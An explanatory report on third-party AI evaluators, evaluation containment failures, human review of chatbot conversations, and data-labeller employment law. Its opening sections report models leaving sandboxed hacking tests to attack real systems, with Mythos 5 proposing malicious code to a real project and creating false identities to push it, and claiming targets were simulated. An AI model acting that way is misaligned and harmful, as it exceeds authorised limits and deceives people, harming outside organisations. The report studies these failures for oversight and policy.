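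Anthropic calls the cause a "misconfiguration" in some places and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies in others. Irregular could have found a wrong setting on its own, but if the companies had different ideas of what they had agreed, neither could have discovered this without asking the other. Irregular's plans include a clearer process for agreeing each challenge's set-up and assumptions with customers, which suggests that there was at least some misunderstanding.

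Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the clash of names to "human oversight". Staff normally check that an invented name does not match a real company or website, but they missed this little-known domain. Irregular offers more of a defence of its monitoring, saying that fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps, and that monitoring software flags most of what happens in a hacking test because the model is supposed to be hacking.

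Spot checks would probably have failed, because there were only six bad runs among Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts. If Anthropic had read a random 10% of them, it would have had a 47% chance of including at least one bad run. For a 95% chance, it would have had to read about 40%. But internet traffic from a machine that should have none is much easier to detect than the difference between an authorised attack and an unauthorised one. Irregular could have set an alarm for any connection to a public address, whatever the model was doing with it.

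Short deadlines probably made matters worse. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results, and in that time it runs thousands of simulations. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, so on that schedule the longest would have left 14 to 38 hours for review. Reading 2,000 transcripts for ten minutes each would take 333 hours. Irregular does not explain who sets these deadlines, but they most likely come from labs with release dates to meet. A lab that wants results in two days is in effect choosing to receive them before anyone has read most of the transcripts.

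Security specialists were unimpressed by Irregular's account. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular did not give the total number of incidents and attributed the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant the clash of names, which accounts for only one of those three. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that Irregular gave few details of its repairs. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular has cut off internet access for every model it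 tests until it has a new way to contain them.

Models from OpenAI and Meta had also broken into outside systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular. As with Mercor, a fault at one vendor had affected several competing labs. Sharing a vendor also helped, because Anthropic's search probably led to the discovery at OpenAI. If each lab had used a different evaluator with the same fault, each would have had to find it alone.

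### Who told the victims

Anthropic had identified its three incidents by Friday 24 July. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. When it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Data-breach laws generally require the company that held the data to inform the people affected, but a company cannot report a break-in it does not know about. The organisations therefore depended on Anthropic or Irregular to tell them. Irregular wrote that it had made sure the affected parties were informed. The Record found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told regulators.

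The contract between Anthropic and Irregular is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which of them had to notify the victims or pay for the damage. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It cited the blameless postmortem, a software engineering practice in which a team looks for weaknesses in its systems rather than a person to punish. There is also a practical reason for this approach, since Irregular can repair only its own environments, while Anthropic decides which models leave the company without safeguards, and on what terms. Anthropic did not say that it accepted legal liability, which is separate from taking charge of the repairs.

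### The UK institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public evaluator, had similar trouble that month while comparing seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

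AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a real attacker. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks to attack and put several systems off limits, but did not explain how the models could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

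| | Anthropic's runs in Irregular's environments | AISI's runs in July |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Limits in the prompt | None on where to search; "no internet access" | Some systems off limits; no rules for using the internet |
| Runs that left the exercise | 7 | 10 of 122 |
| Longest delay before discovery | About seven months | Three days |
| How it came to light | A search of old transcripts | An alarm about unusual network traffic |

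An alarm in AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, although it was not designed to watch evaluations. AISI stopped every run within an hour. This supports the view that Irregular could have caught its incidents by monitoring connections. OpenAI, one of the labs whose models were involved, learned of the AISI incident only on 3 August, six days after AISI detected it and one day before AISI published its report.

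The two cases also show how much a result depends on the set-up. Mythos 5 acted outside the limits in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's July search had found six such runs in 141,006. The rates are not directly comparable. Anthropic's total covers several models and many tests that were probably sealed, while AISI's task was unusually hard and its internet connection was open. Still, a lab that had seen only the July figure would have thought this behaviour extremely rare. Anthropic's own testing before release had shown no sign of it.

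In October, AISI (2026) followed up with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), describes experiments in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree.

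The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This advice is sensible for labs too, because the explanation that the model believed it was being tested is convenient for everyone involved, and Anthropic's first account had relied on it.

By then, AISI had tried a safer way to test for the same behaviour. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole outside world, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real person. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. But a model may act differently in a simulation, so Anthropic was cautious about its own replication, in which newer Claude models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared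 with 80% for Mythos 5.

### A setup error in the December test

AISI made a different mistake in a test it published on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was defending the network.

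The error in December affected the measurement but put no outsider at risk. It made the network look easier to break into than it was. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the comparison between the models is still sound and the jump in ability is real. However, the result cannot establish whether the newer models would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

Errors in a test can also hide a model's ability. A model that wrongly concludes a task has no permitted solution may spend its time on the wrong approach, and its failure will look like a lack of skill. The mistaken prompts in July could have had this effect. Anyone who uses an evaluator's score to decide on a release therefore needs to know how the test was set up and whether any known errors would raise or lower the score.

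### Who pays, and what evaluators may see

Irregular's customers are the labs whose models it tests. It published its account only after the customers involved had published theirs, "out of respect for their respective processes". That is ordinary commercial courtesy, and there may have been good reasons to let the labs finish their investigations. As a result, though, the company that knew most about the fault was the last to explain it. AISI, which the British government funds, reported its own failure within a week and named both companies' models.

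METR does not take payment from labs for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This gives it one less reason to please labs, but METR and AISI both need a lab's consent to test an unreleased model. An evaluator could lose that work by displeasing a lab, even if its funding comes from elsewhere.

METR is also becoming the reviewer for a large part of the field. Anthropic has engaged it to investigate all four incidents, and AISI intends to have it review the July incident. METR already assesses Anthropic's risk reports and has tested the company's internal monitoring. METR's staff is small, and few other organisations have the access or experience to find its mistakes. Having several evaluators at each lab, as the AI Evaluator Forum has requested, would help, provided they do not all use the same environments and methods.

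METR's investigation has generous terms by the standards of the field. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic could therefore in principle end it early, though it has promised METR as much time as METR considers necessary. Tests before a release are usually much shorter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some models, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had six months.

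Testing time matters most when a flaw is rare. Suppose one attempt in 2,000 would expose a flaw. A tester who makes 200 independent attempts has less than a 10% chance of finding it, while a group that makes 10,000 has more than a 99% chance. A brief test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety, however skilled and independent the tester.

Contracted red-teamers often work alone and for short periods. When OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it told applicants that they might contribute as little as five to ten hours in a year. It offered to pay them but warned that projects often required non-disclosure agreements or stayed confidential indefinitely. A chemist who spends an afternoon attacking a model may find a problem by trying something that the lab's staff would never have tried. But she probably doesn't know what other testers found or whether the lab fixed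 the problem. If it didn't, a non-disclosure agreement can prevent her from telling the public, and evaluators who break such an agreement have little whistleblower protection.

Firms such as Gray Swan, which tests leading models before release, can offer more attempts and more continuity. Gray Swan also runs public contests with cash prizes for breaking models. In one 2025 contest, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. Prizes encourage testers to find failures, while a continuing contract may discourage them from pressing too hard. But contestants choose the attacks most likely to win, so the success rate is a poor measure of how often a model would fail in normal use.

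After the July incidents, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Semafor that evaluators could follow every best practice and still "probably need new best practices". Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called keeping a model off the internet one of the "basic control measures". Mittelsteadt's view is more convincing for Irregular's incidents, because the Claude models used an open connection that could have been closed without any new technique. Fredrikson's point is stronger for models that can find unknown flaws and escape from a correctly sealed environment.

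### What California makes developers disclose

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

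The law does not require a developer to use an outside evaluator. A developer that does use one need not publish the evaluator's fee, the length and depth of its access, or the terms that limit what it can say. The developer can also redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. It could therefore comply by stating that an evaluator had tested the model for dangerous abilities, without mentioning that the evaluator had two days and could publish nothing without permission. Such a statement would be far more useful if it included who paid, how many days the evaluator had, which version of the model it tested, and who could veto publication.

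SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Its definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risks that have materialized, so the break-ins during Irregular's tests probably fell outside it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed them anyway, but this law might not require a lab to disclose a similar incident.

### When distance from the lab helps

Outside evaluators' independence from the labs helps most when they decide what to test and what to publish. AISI could run two companies' models on the same task and name both when they misbehaved. Neither company could easily have done this to the other. The prospect of outside review can also improve a lab's own work. Anthropic found its January incident while preparing transcripts for METR, after its own search had missed it.

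Comparing several labs' models also carries a risk, because one company's model can affect the test of another's. During AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that Mythos 5 had left in public. Evaluators need to keep the models' runs separate to be sure whose behaviour they are measuring.

Separation between a lab and its outside evaluators causes the most harm in the engineering of tests. An evaluator may not know how much more persistent a new model is than the last one, and may keep a set-up that was safe for the older model, as AISI did. The lab may assume that somebody else has closed a connection, as Anthropic did. These failures come from missing information, most of which a lab can supply without having any say over the findings.

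Evaluators should not show a lab their tasks in advance, because the lab could then train its model to pass them, deliberately or by accident. But the lab can check the containment without seeing the tasks. The evaluator could give it a copy of the environment with the same network settings but no tasks, and the lab's model could try to get out. In Irregular's case, this would have revealed the open connection, and with that connection closed, the fictional company's name would have done no harm.

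## Who answers to users when vendors read their conversations?

Content reviewers read what real people have typed, often thinking nobody would see it, whereas evaluators such as Irregular mostly test models on invented tasks. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed health topics with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances. If a vendor's worker misuses such a conversation or misses a threat in it, the user probably won't know the vendor exists.

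### How a conversation reaches a reviewer

Labs have people read conversations either to improve a model or to enforce their rules. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe how OpenAI does this to improve ChatGPT. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate and criticise the replies. Part of their job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with them.

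The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the text through Privacy Filter, an AI model that removes personal information. OpenAI acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through, warning that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). If the filter caught 98% of identifying details, a conversation containing five of them would still have a nearly 10% chance of reaching the reviewer with at least one intact.

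Even with names removed, the details in a conversation can identify the user. For example, a woman who writes that she is the only midwife on a small island and is divorcing the harbourmaster would be recognizable to anyone who lives there. OpenAI's reviewers sometimes also see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which can show what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live.

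Anthropic told reporters that it uses human review for users who have switched on a setting that allows it, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

Rule enforcement usually starts with software. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known prohibited material. Users can also report content. Trained staff or contractors (OpenAI calls them "trained personnel") then assess flagged conversations in context, and a small number of high-risk cases go on to more expert review. A lab cannot permanently separate these conversations from their accounts, because a reviewer may decide to close the account.

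### What a reviewer can do about a threat to life

A contractor who rates replies has no authority over the person who wrote the prompt. At OpenAI, that authority belongs to "a small team trained on our usage policies", according to a 2025 statement that Al-Sibai quotes in Futurism. The team can ban accounts, and if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that ChatGPT directs suicidal users to helplines, and that OpenAI does not automatically call the police about them, out of respect for their privacy.

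It is less clear what happens when a Project Lily contractor finds a threat that the software missed. She would need a quick way to send it to the team that can act. Someone would then have to link the conversation to an account, since she never saw the username. A lab that removes names before review therefore needs a way to restore them in an emergency, and a rule about who may do so.

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI said in a letter to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it. Eight months later, Canadian police allege, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)).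 OpenAI employees had debated whether to alert the police about messages sent over several days that described gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Newser's *Before Mass Shooting, OpenAI Flagged Teen's Activity* (2026).

Sam Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police, DW reported. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says its criteria now allow for users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. The company also told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account today, according to The Logic.

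The software found the account, people read the messages, and employees discussed calling the police. The failure was in deciding how much evidence justified a call, so outsourcing does not explain it. A contractor with the same worry would have faced the same threshold and would also have had to get an employee's attention.

### What Meta's reviewers saw

Four contract workers told Business Insider in 2025 that they had seen the real names, phone numbers, email addresses and selfies of people talking to Meta's chatbots (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). They worked through the platforms Alignerr and Scale AI's Outlier. They said some users treated the chatbot as a friend or romantic partner and sent it explicit photos.

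Meta replied that it has strict policies on access to personal data and that "we intentionally limit what personal information they see". It added that contractors on projects to personalise its AI may see certain personal information, as its privacy policies and AI terms allow. The workers and Meta may both be right, because Meta could limit what reviewers see and still let some of them see names. The workers also said that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar ones for other companies. Four people's recollections are weak evidence for that comparison, but if they are right, the client has more influence than the vendor over how much a reviewer sees.

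Smart glasses raise a harder problem because they also record people who never agreed to any terms. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that Sama's workers in Nairobi were labelling footage from Meta's glasses. Workers described seeing people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank cards and faces that automatic blurring had missed. Meta said it informs users in its terms that people may review what they share with its AI, and that it filters the material first. This may be enough for the wearer, but it does little for others who are recorded, such as a partner walking through the bedroom.

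Meta ended its work with Sama in April, saying that Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama disputed. It isn't clear how many of the 1,108 workers who then received notice had worked on the glasses. Changing vendors would not in itself make the footage less intimate, because what reviewers see depends on what the glasses record and how well Meta filters it.

### Who is answerable under European law

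The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

Suppose a man in Lyon asks a chatbot about his depression. The lab sends the conversation to a vendor abroad, where a worker grades the reply. The lab is the controller, because it chose to use his conversation to improve its model, and the vendor is the processor. Because the conversation concerns his health, the lab needs a narrower legal ground than usual for this use, such as explicit consent. It must also tell him which companies, or at least what kinds of company, receive his data. If he asks, it generally has to name them, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 in a case about the Austrian postal service. If the vendor kept a copy to train its own software, it would become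 a controller for that use and answer for it directly.

The GDPR also dictates much of the contract between the two companies. The lab must require the vendor to:

- use the conversations only on the lab's documented instructions;
- bind everyone who reads them to confidentiality;
- keep them secure, and help the lab deal with any breach;
- get the lab's permission before using a subcontractor, and impose the same duties on it;
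- help the lab answer users who ask to see or delete their data;
- delete or return the data when the work ends;
- submit to audits.

Freelancers are harder to classify under this scheme. A vendor's employee acts under the vendor's authority and needs no data-processing contract of her own. A self-employed reviewer who works at home on her own computer might count as part of the vendor's team or as a subcontractor, depending on how closely the vendor directs her. If she is a subcontractor, the lab has to approve her, and she needs a contract that gives her the same data duties as the vendor.

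If something goes wrong, the man in Lyon can sue the lab, the vendor or both. The vendor is liable only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or departed from the lab's lawful instructions. If both are responsible for the harm, he can recover the full amount from either, and the companies settle their shares between themselves. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that a controller, here the lab, cannot avoid liability just by showing that someone under its authority, such as a reviewer, ignored its instructions.

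In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice dealt with an argument similar to one labs might make, that a conversation without a name is no longer personal data. An EU agency that handles failing banks had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. But it held that the agency's duty to inform people depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected their comments. Constantin concludes that OpenAI likewise owed users an explanation when it collected their chats, whether or not a contractor could tell who wrote them.

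That reasoning is sound, although the case concerned a parallel regulation for EU institutions. It doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI could argue that a general statement about sharing data with service providers is enough, and a regulator would have to decide whether that statement tells an ordinary user that a person might read their chats. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI told users this, the company did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after the story appeared.

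On paper, European law clearly makes the lab responsible to users, whether its own staff or a vendor's read their conversations. Users can sometimes sue the vendor too, but they first have to find out that someone mishandled their data.

### The American lawsuit over ChatGPT reviewers

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a user's case often depends on what the company disclosed and what the user agreed to. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports their allegations that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent and that OpenAI therefore misled them about privacy.

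The number is plausible. If 300 contractors each read 40 conversations a day for 250 days, they would read 3 million in a year. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so even if each had just one conversation a week, the contractors would read only about one in 16,000 conversations.

OpenAI has acknowledged the reviews but not the claim that users never consented. It set out a likely defence in a separate privacy case in August, when it argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms which "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). American courts do not always accept such terms as consent to everything they could cover. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that consent depends on whether a reasonable user who read the terms would understand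 that they were agreeing to the particular practice. Such a user could more readily take "third parties" to mean a cloud-storage company than a freelancer reading about their divorce. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

The case is at an early stage, with no reported ruling on its merits. A judge would have to certify the class before the two plaintiffs could represent other users.

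### What human review catches, and who does it best

Human reviewers are hard to replace in detecting possible violence because dangerous users are so rare. Suppose 900 of ChatGPT's 900 million users are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would produce 810 correct warnings and about 90,000 false ones. If OpenAI sent every warning to the police, more than 99% would be false. About 190 people working full time could review them all in a week, at five minutes each. A large lab could employ that many people itself, so it needs vendors less for this work than for labelling.

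People also notice problems that nobody has built a test for. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said its automated evaluations and trials with users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. This is good evidence for the value of human judgment, but weaker evidence for the need to read private chats, because the testers could hold their own conversations. Real chats are more useful for finding problems that testers would struggle to imitate, such as a model that comes to affirm a distressed user's delusions over several weeks.

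Software can do some of this review with less intrusion. Anthropic's Clio, announced in 2024, uses Claude to summarise and group conversations, so staff can see patterns across many users without reading individual chats. This helps them spot trends, but not judge whether a particular reply was good.

No published study has compared how a lab's employees and a vendor's workers judge the same conversations. Paul Barrett of New York University argued in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020) that Facebook should employ its moderators directly, since most of them worked for vendors. He cited Mark Zuckerberg's acknowledgement that reviewers decided wrongly in more than one in ten cases. That figure shows that review was unreliable, but without an error rate for employees doing the same work, it doesn't show that outsourcing was the cause.

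Employees do not necessarily respect users' privacy more than contractors do. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, alleged that Amazon's camera company Ring had given every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, full access to customers' videos. The worst snooping it described was by an employee, who had watched thousands of recordings of women in bedrooms, bathrooms and other private spaces. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. Tighter limits on access would have protected customers more than replacing the contractors with employees.

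Harm to reviewers can affect their accuracy. A psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who had worked for Sama and were suing in Kenya, though people who sue are not a representative sample. The disorder can impair concentration and make people avoid reminders of what hurt them. A reviewer who skims the worst part of a conversation may miss the sentence that shows a threat is real. Shorter shifts on violent material and access to counselling can therefore also improve review, whoever employs the reviewer.

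In 2019 the Guardian reported that contractors regularly heard extremely sensitive recordings of people using Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple apologised, restricted the listening to its own employees, and stopped keeping recordings unless users opted in. The opt-in probably mattered more to most users than the move in-house, because nobody would listen to them unless they had agreed.

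## Who is legally the employer?

When Apple restricted Siri recordings to its own employees, it also settled who was responsible for the people who listened to them. Most outsourced workers lack that certainty. A vendor may classify them as independent contractors when they are legally employees, and the lab may share the vendor's duties to them even without a contract with them. Courts decide both questions largely by looking at who controls the work, so supervising workers to protect its secrets can also help make a lab liable for their wages.

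Whether workers are contractors or employees can make a large difference to what they are owed. Suppose a platform pays a worker in California $20 an hour for 40 hours a week, and she spends another 10 unpaid hours finishing tasks that overran. As a contractor, she receives $800. If she were an employee, and her employer knew or should have known about the extra hours, it would owe her time and a half for them, or another $300. For 1,000 such workers over 48 weeks, the difference is $14.4 million.

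### Employee or contractor?

Consider a freelancer who labels data full-time through a platform that chooses her tasks, fixes her rate and monitors her computer. California would apply its "ABC" test, which the state's supreme court adopted in 2018 in a case about delivery drivers and the legislature wrote into law the next year. The test presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves all of the following:

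- **A:** she is free from its control and direction, both under the contract and in practice;
- **B:** her work is outside the usual course of its business;
- **C:** she customarily runs an independent business or trade of the same kind.

The platform would probably fail the test. It controls her tasks and watches her do them, and someone who labels full-time for one platform rarely has a labelling business of her own. Part B is the hardest to satisfy, because a company that sells labelled data can't easily argue that labelling is outside its usual business. It could say that it only connects workers with clients, but the California courts rejected a similar argument from Uber about its drivers in 2020. Voters then exempted app-based drivers from the test, but not labellers. Licensed doctors, lawyers and accountants fall under an older and looser test when they provide professional services.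 A vendor might claim that exemption for a lawyer who writes rubrics, though it is debatable whether grading a chatbot is legal practice.

Federal wage law has no such presumption. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a final rule, effective 22 January 2027, that classifies workers by whether they are in business for themselves or depend on a company for work as an employee does. The test has five factors, and the two "core" factors carry the most weight. If both indicate the same classification, it is very likely to be correct.

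| Factor | Suggests she is an employee | Suggests she is a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Control (core) | The platform assigns tasks, limits her time and monitors her | She picks her hours and can work for rivals |
| Profit or loss (core) | She can earn more only by working longer or faster | She can negotiate her rate or hire help |
| Skill | The platform teaches her all she needs | She brings specialist training |
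| Permanence | The work continues with no end date | Projects are sporadic or have fixed end dates |
| Integrated production | Her labels go into the dataset that the platform sells | Her work is separate from the platform's production |

The profit factor clearly favours employment. In November 2025 Mercor ended a Meta project on which about 5,000 contractors earned $21 an hour, and offered them similar work at $16. They could accept the lower rate or leave, whereas people in business for themselves can usually respond to a price cut in other ways.

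Control is harder to judge, because many labellers can choose their hours. Under the rule, deadlines and quality standards that are common in contracts between businesses do not count for or against employee status. But according to the U.S. Department of Labor, detailed instructions on how, when or where to work may indicate employment even if the company calls them quality control. Requiring workers to keep monitoring software running and follow a prescribed sequence of steps would probably count towards employment, while requiring each rubric to be accurate and complete probably would not.

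Actual practice also matters more than the contract. Holecek, Kilberg and Kolesk (2026), in *How DOL Rule Would Preserve App-Based Contractor Work*, a law-firm article on the proposed version of the rule, point out that a right to negotiate rates or work for competitors means less if the worker cannot use it in practice. The full-time freelancer is therefore probably an employee under the federal test too, though the platform has a better argument than in California. A geophysicist who writes test questions for ten hours a week between consulting jobs is more likely to be a contractor. If the law treats either of them as an employee, she cannot waive the minimum wage.

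The federal rule is only the department's reading of the statute, and judges may disagree with it. The rule also leaves stricter state tests in place, so a platform that satisfies it can still lose a case in California.

### When the lab is an employer too

A worker can have more than one employer for the same job. DLA Piper's *US Department of Labor proposes rule clarifying joint employer status* (2026) explains that joint employers are "jointly and severally liable" for wages and damages, which means a worker can collect the whole amount from either. This matters especially when a vendor runs out of money. Sama, for example, is winding down, and a judgment against it alone may be worth little to its former staff.

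In April 2026 the Department of Labor proposed a separate test for joint employment under federal wage law. *DOL's Joint Employer Proposal* (HR Law Watch, 2026) lists the test's four factors: whether the second company can hire or fire the worker, substantially supervises her schedule or conditions, sets her rate and method of pay, and keeps her employment records.

A lab would probably not be liable under this test for a typical Mercor project. Mercor hires the workers, pays them and keeps the records. The lab can end the project, but that is different from dismissing a particular worker. Workers who log in to the lab's own software have a stronger case. If Meta's system tracked bathroom breaks at Sama, as Grace said, Meta was supervising working conditions quite closely. But supervision is only one of the four factors, and the others would mostly point to Sama as the employer.

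A different agency, the National Labor Relations Board, decides whether a client has to bargain with a vendor's union. In February 2026 it formally reinstated a rule from 2020. Under this rule, a company is a joint employer only if it has and uses "substantial direct and immediate control" over matters such as wages, hours, dismissal or supervision, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The change had no practical effect because a court had already struck down a broader definition. The Service Employees International Union is challenging the 2020 rule in a federal appeals court (Holland & Knight, 2026). If the union wins, a lab that controls pay or the pace of work through its vendor could more easily be found a joint employer.

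California also makes some companies share liability for the wages of workers supplied by a labour contractor, even if the companies do not control the work. But the law applies to work on the company's premises or worksite, so it is poorly suited to people who label data at home.

### Does the law reward distance?

A lab that wants accurate labels should answer workers' questions, correct their mistakes and check who is handling its files. Its lawyers may prefer that it deal only with the vendor's managers, because supervising workers directly could make the lab their legal employer. There is precedent for this concern. In 2000, Microsoft agreed to pay $97 million to settle claims by long-term temporary workers and freelancers who had missed out on employee benefits while working alongside its staff.

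There is some evidence that Google acts on this concern. In 2018 the Guardian obtained a Google training document that told employees not to give vendors' staff perks such as T-shirts or invite them to company-wide meetings. The newspaper judged that Google was particularly worried about becoming a joint employer. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google had dropped a rule requiring its American suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance, which could help it avoid bargaining with their unions. Google kept its distance on perks and pay in these cases, but neither shows a lab weakening a security or quality check to avoid liability. That part of the argument is still an inference about incentives.

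Under the proposed federal test, the incentive is also smaller than it first appears. The Employer Handbook's *How Much Control Does It Take to Become a Joint Employer?* describes exceptions for routine compliance and brand protection. A lab could probably require a vendor to encrypt files and run background checks with little legal risk. The risk rises when the lab's own staff direct particular workers day to day. Unfortunately, that kind of direct contact also seems to help workers apply difficult safety rules.

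The test also gives more weight to control that a company uses than to control it only reserves. A lab whose contract lets it supervise workers therefore looks less like an employer if it never does so. Companies can reduce the risk of being treated as employers by auditing the vendor's systems instead of supervising its workers, but audits don't help labellers who are unsure what a rule means.

### The lawsuits against vendors

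Workers have sued Mercor over their status as contractors, the monitoring of their computers, and the exposure of their personal data in the March breach. A worker can win damages for exposed data whether or not she was an employee, but a claim for overtime fails if she was correctly classified as a contractor. Monitoring can matter to both kinds of claim. If Mercor's software logs a worker's time to the second, she could use the log to help prove that Mercor controlled her work and that she worked more hours than it paid for.

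Scale AI has faced similar claims for longer. In December 2024 a former Outlier worker sued in San Francisco, alleging that Scale had underpaid workers and misclassified them as contractors, and another worker filed a similar suit the next month. A separate group alleged psychological harm from tasks about violence and abuse. The Labor Department had also been investigating whether Scale complied with federal wage law, but TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that the department had dropped the investigation, which left the workers' claims undecided.

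That same month, a worker on Surge AI's DataAnnotation platform filed a proposed class action in San Francisco, alleging that Surge had misclassified its workers and failed to pay them for training. Vendors usually argue in their defence that the work is flexible and that workers are free to work for rivals.

No reported judgment in these cases has decided whether labellers are employees. A ruling may take a long time, because platforms' contracts commonly send disputes to private arbitration, one worker at a time. The US Supreme Court upheld such clauses for employees in 2018. An arbitrator's decision doesn't bind other arbitrators or courts. Companies also have good reason to settle a strong class action before judgment, because losing could change the status of everyone on the platform.

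### GlobalLogic's raters and Alphabet

Many of GlobalLogic's raters were already employees of GlobalLogic or a subcontractor, so they wanted to know whether Google's parent, Alphabet, was responsible too.

Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people working on Google's AI products, without warning and in at least two rounds. Some had been organising over pay and conditions with the Alphabet Workers Union. Two workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board that GlobalLogic had dismissed them unfairly, one of them after raising questions about pay. Workers suspected retaliation, but automation is another possible explanation, because internal documents that Wired saw indicated that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system that could rate answers automatically.

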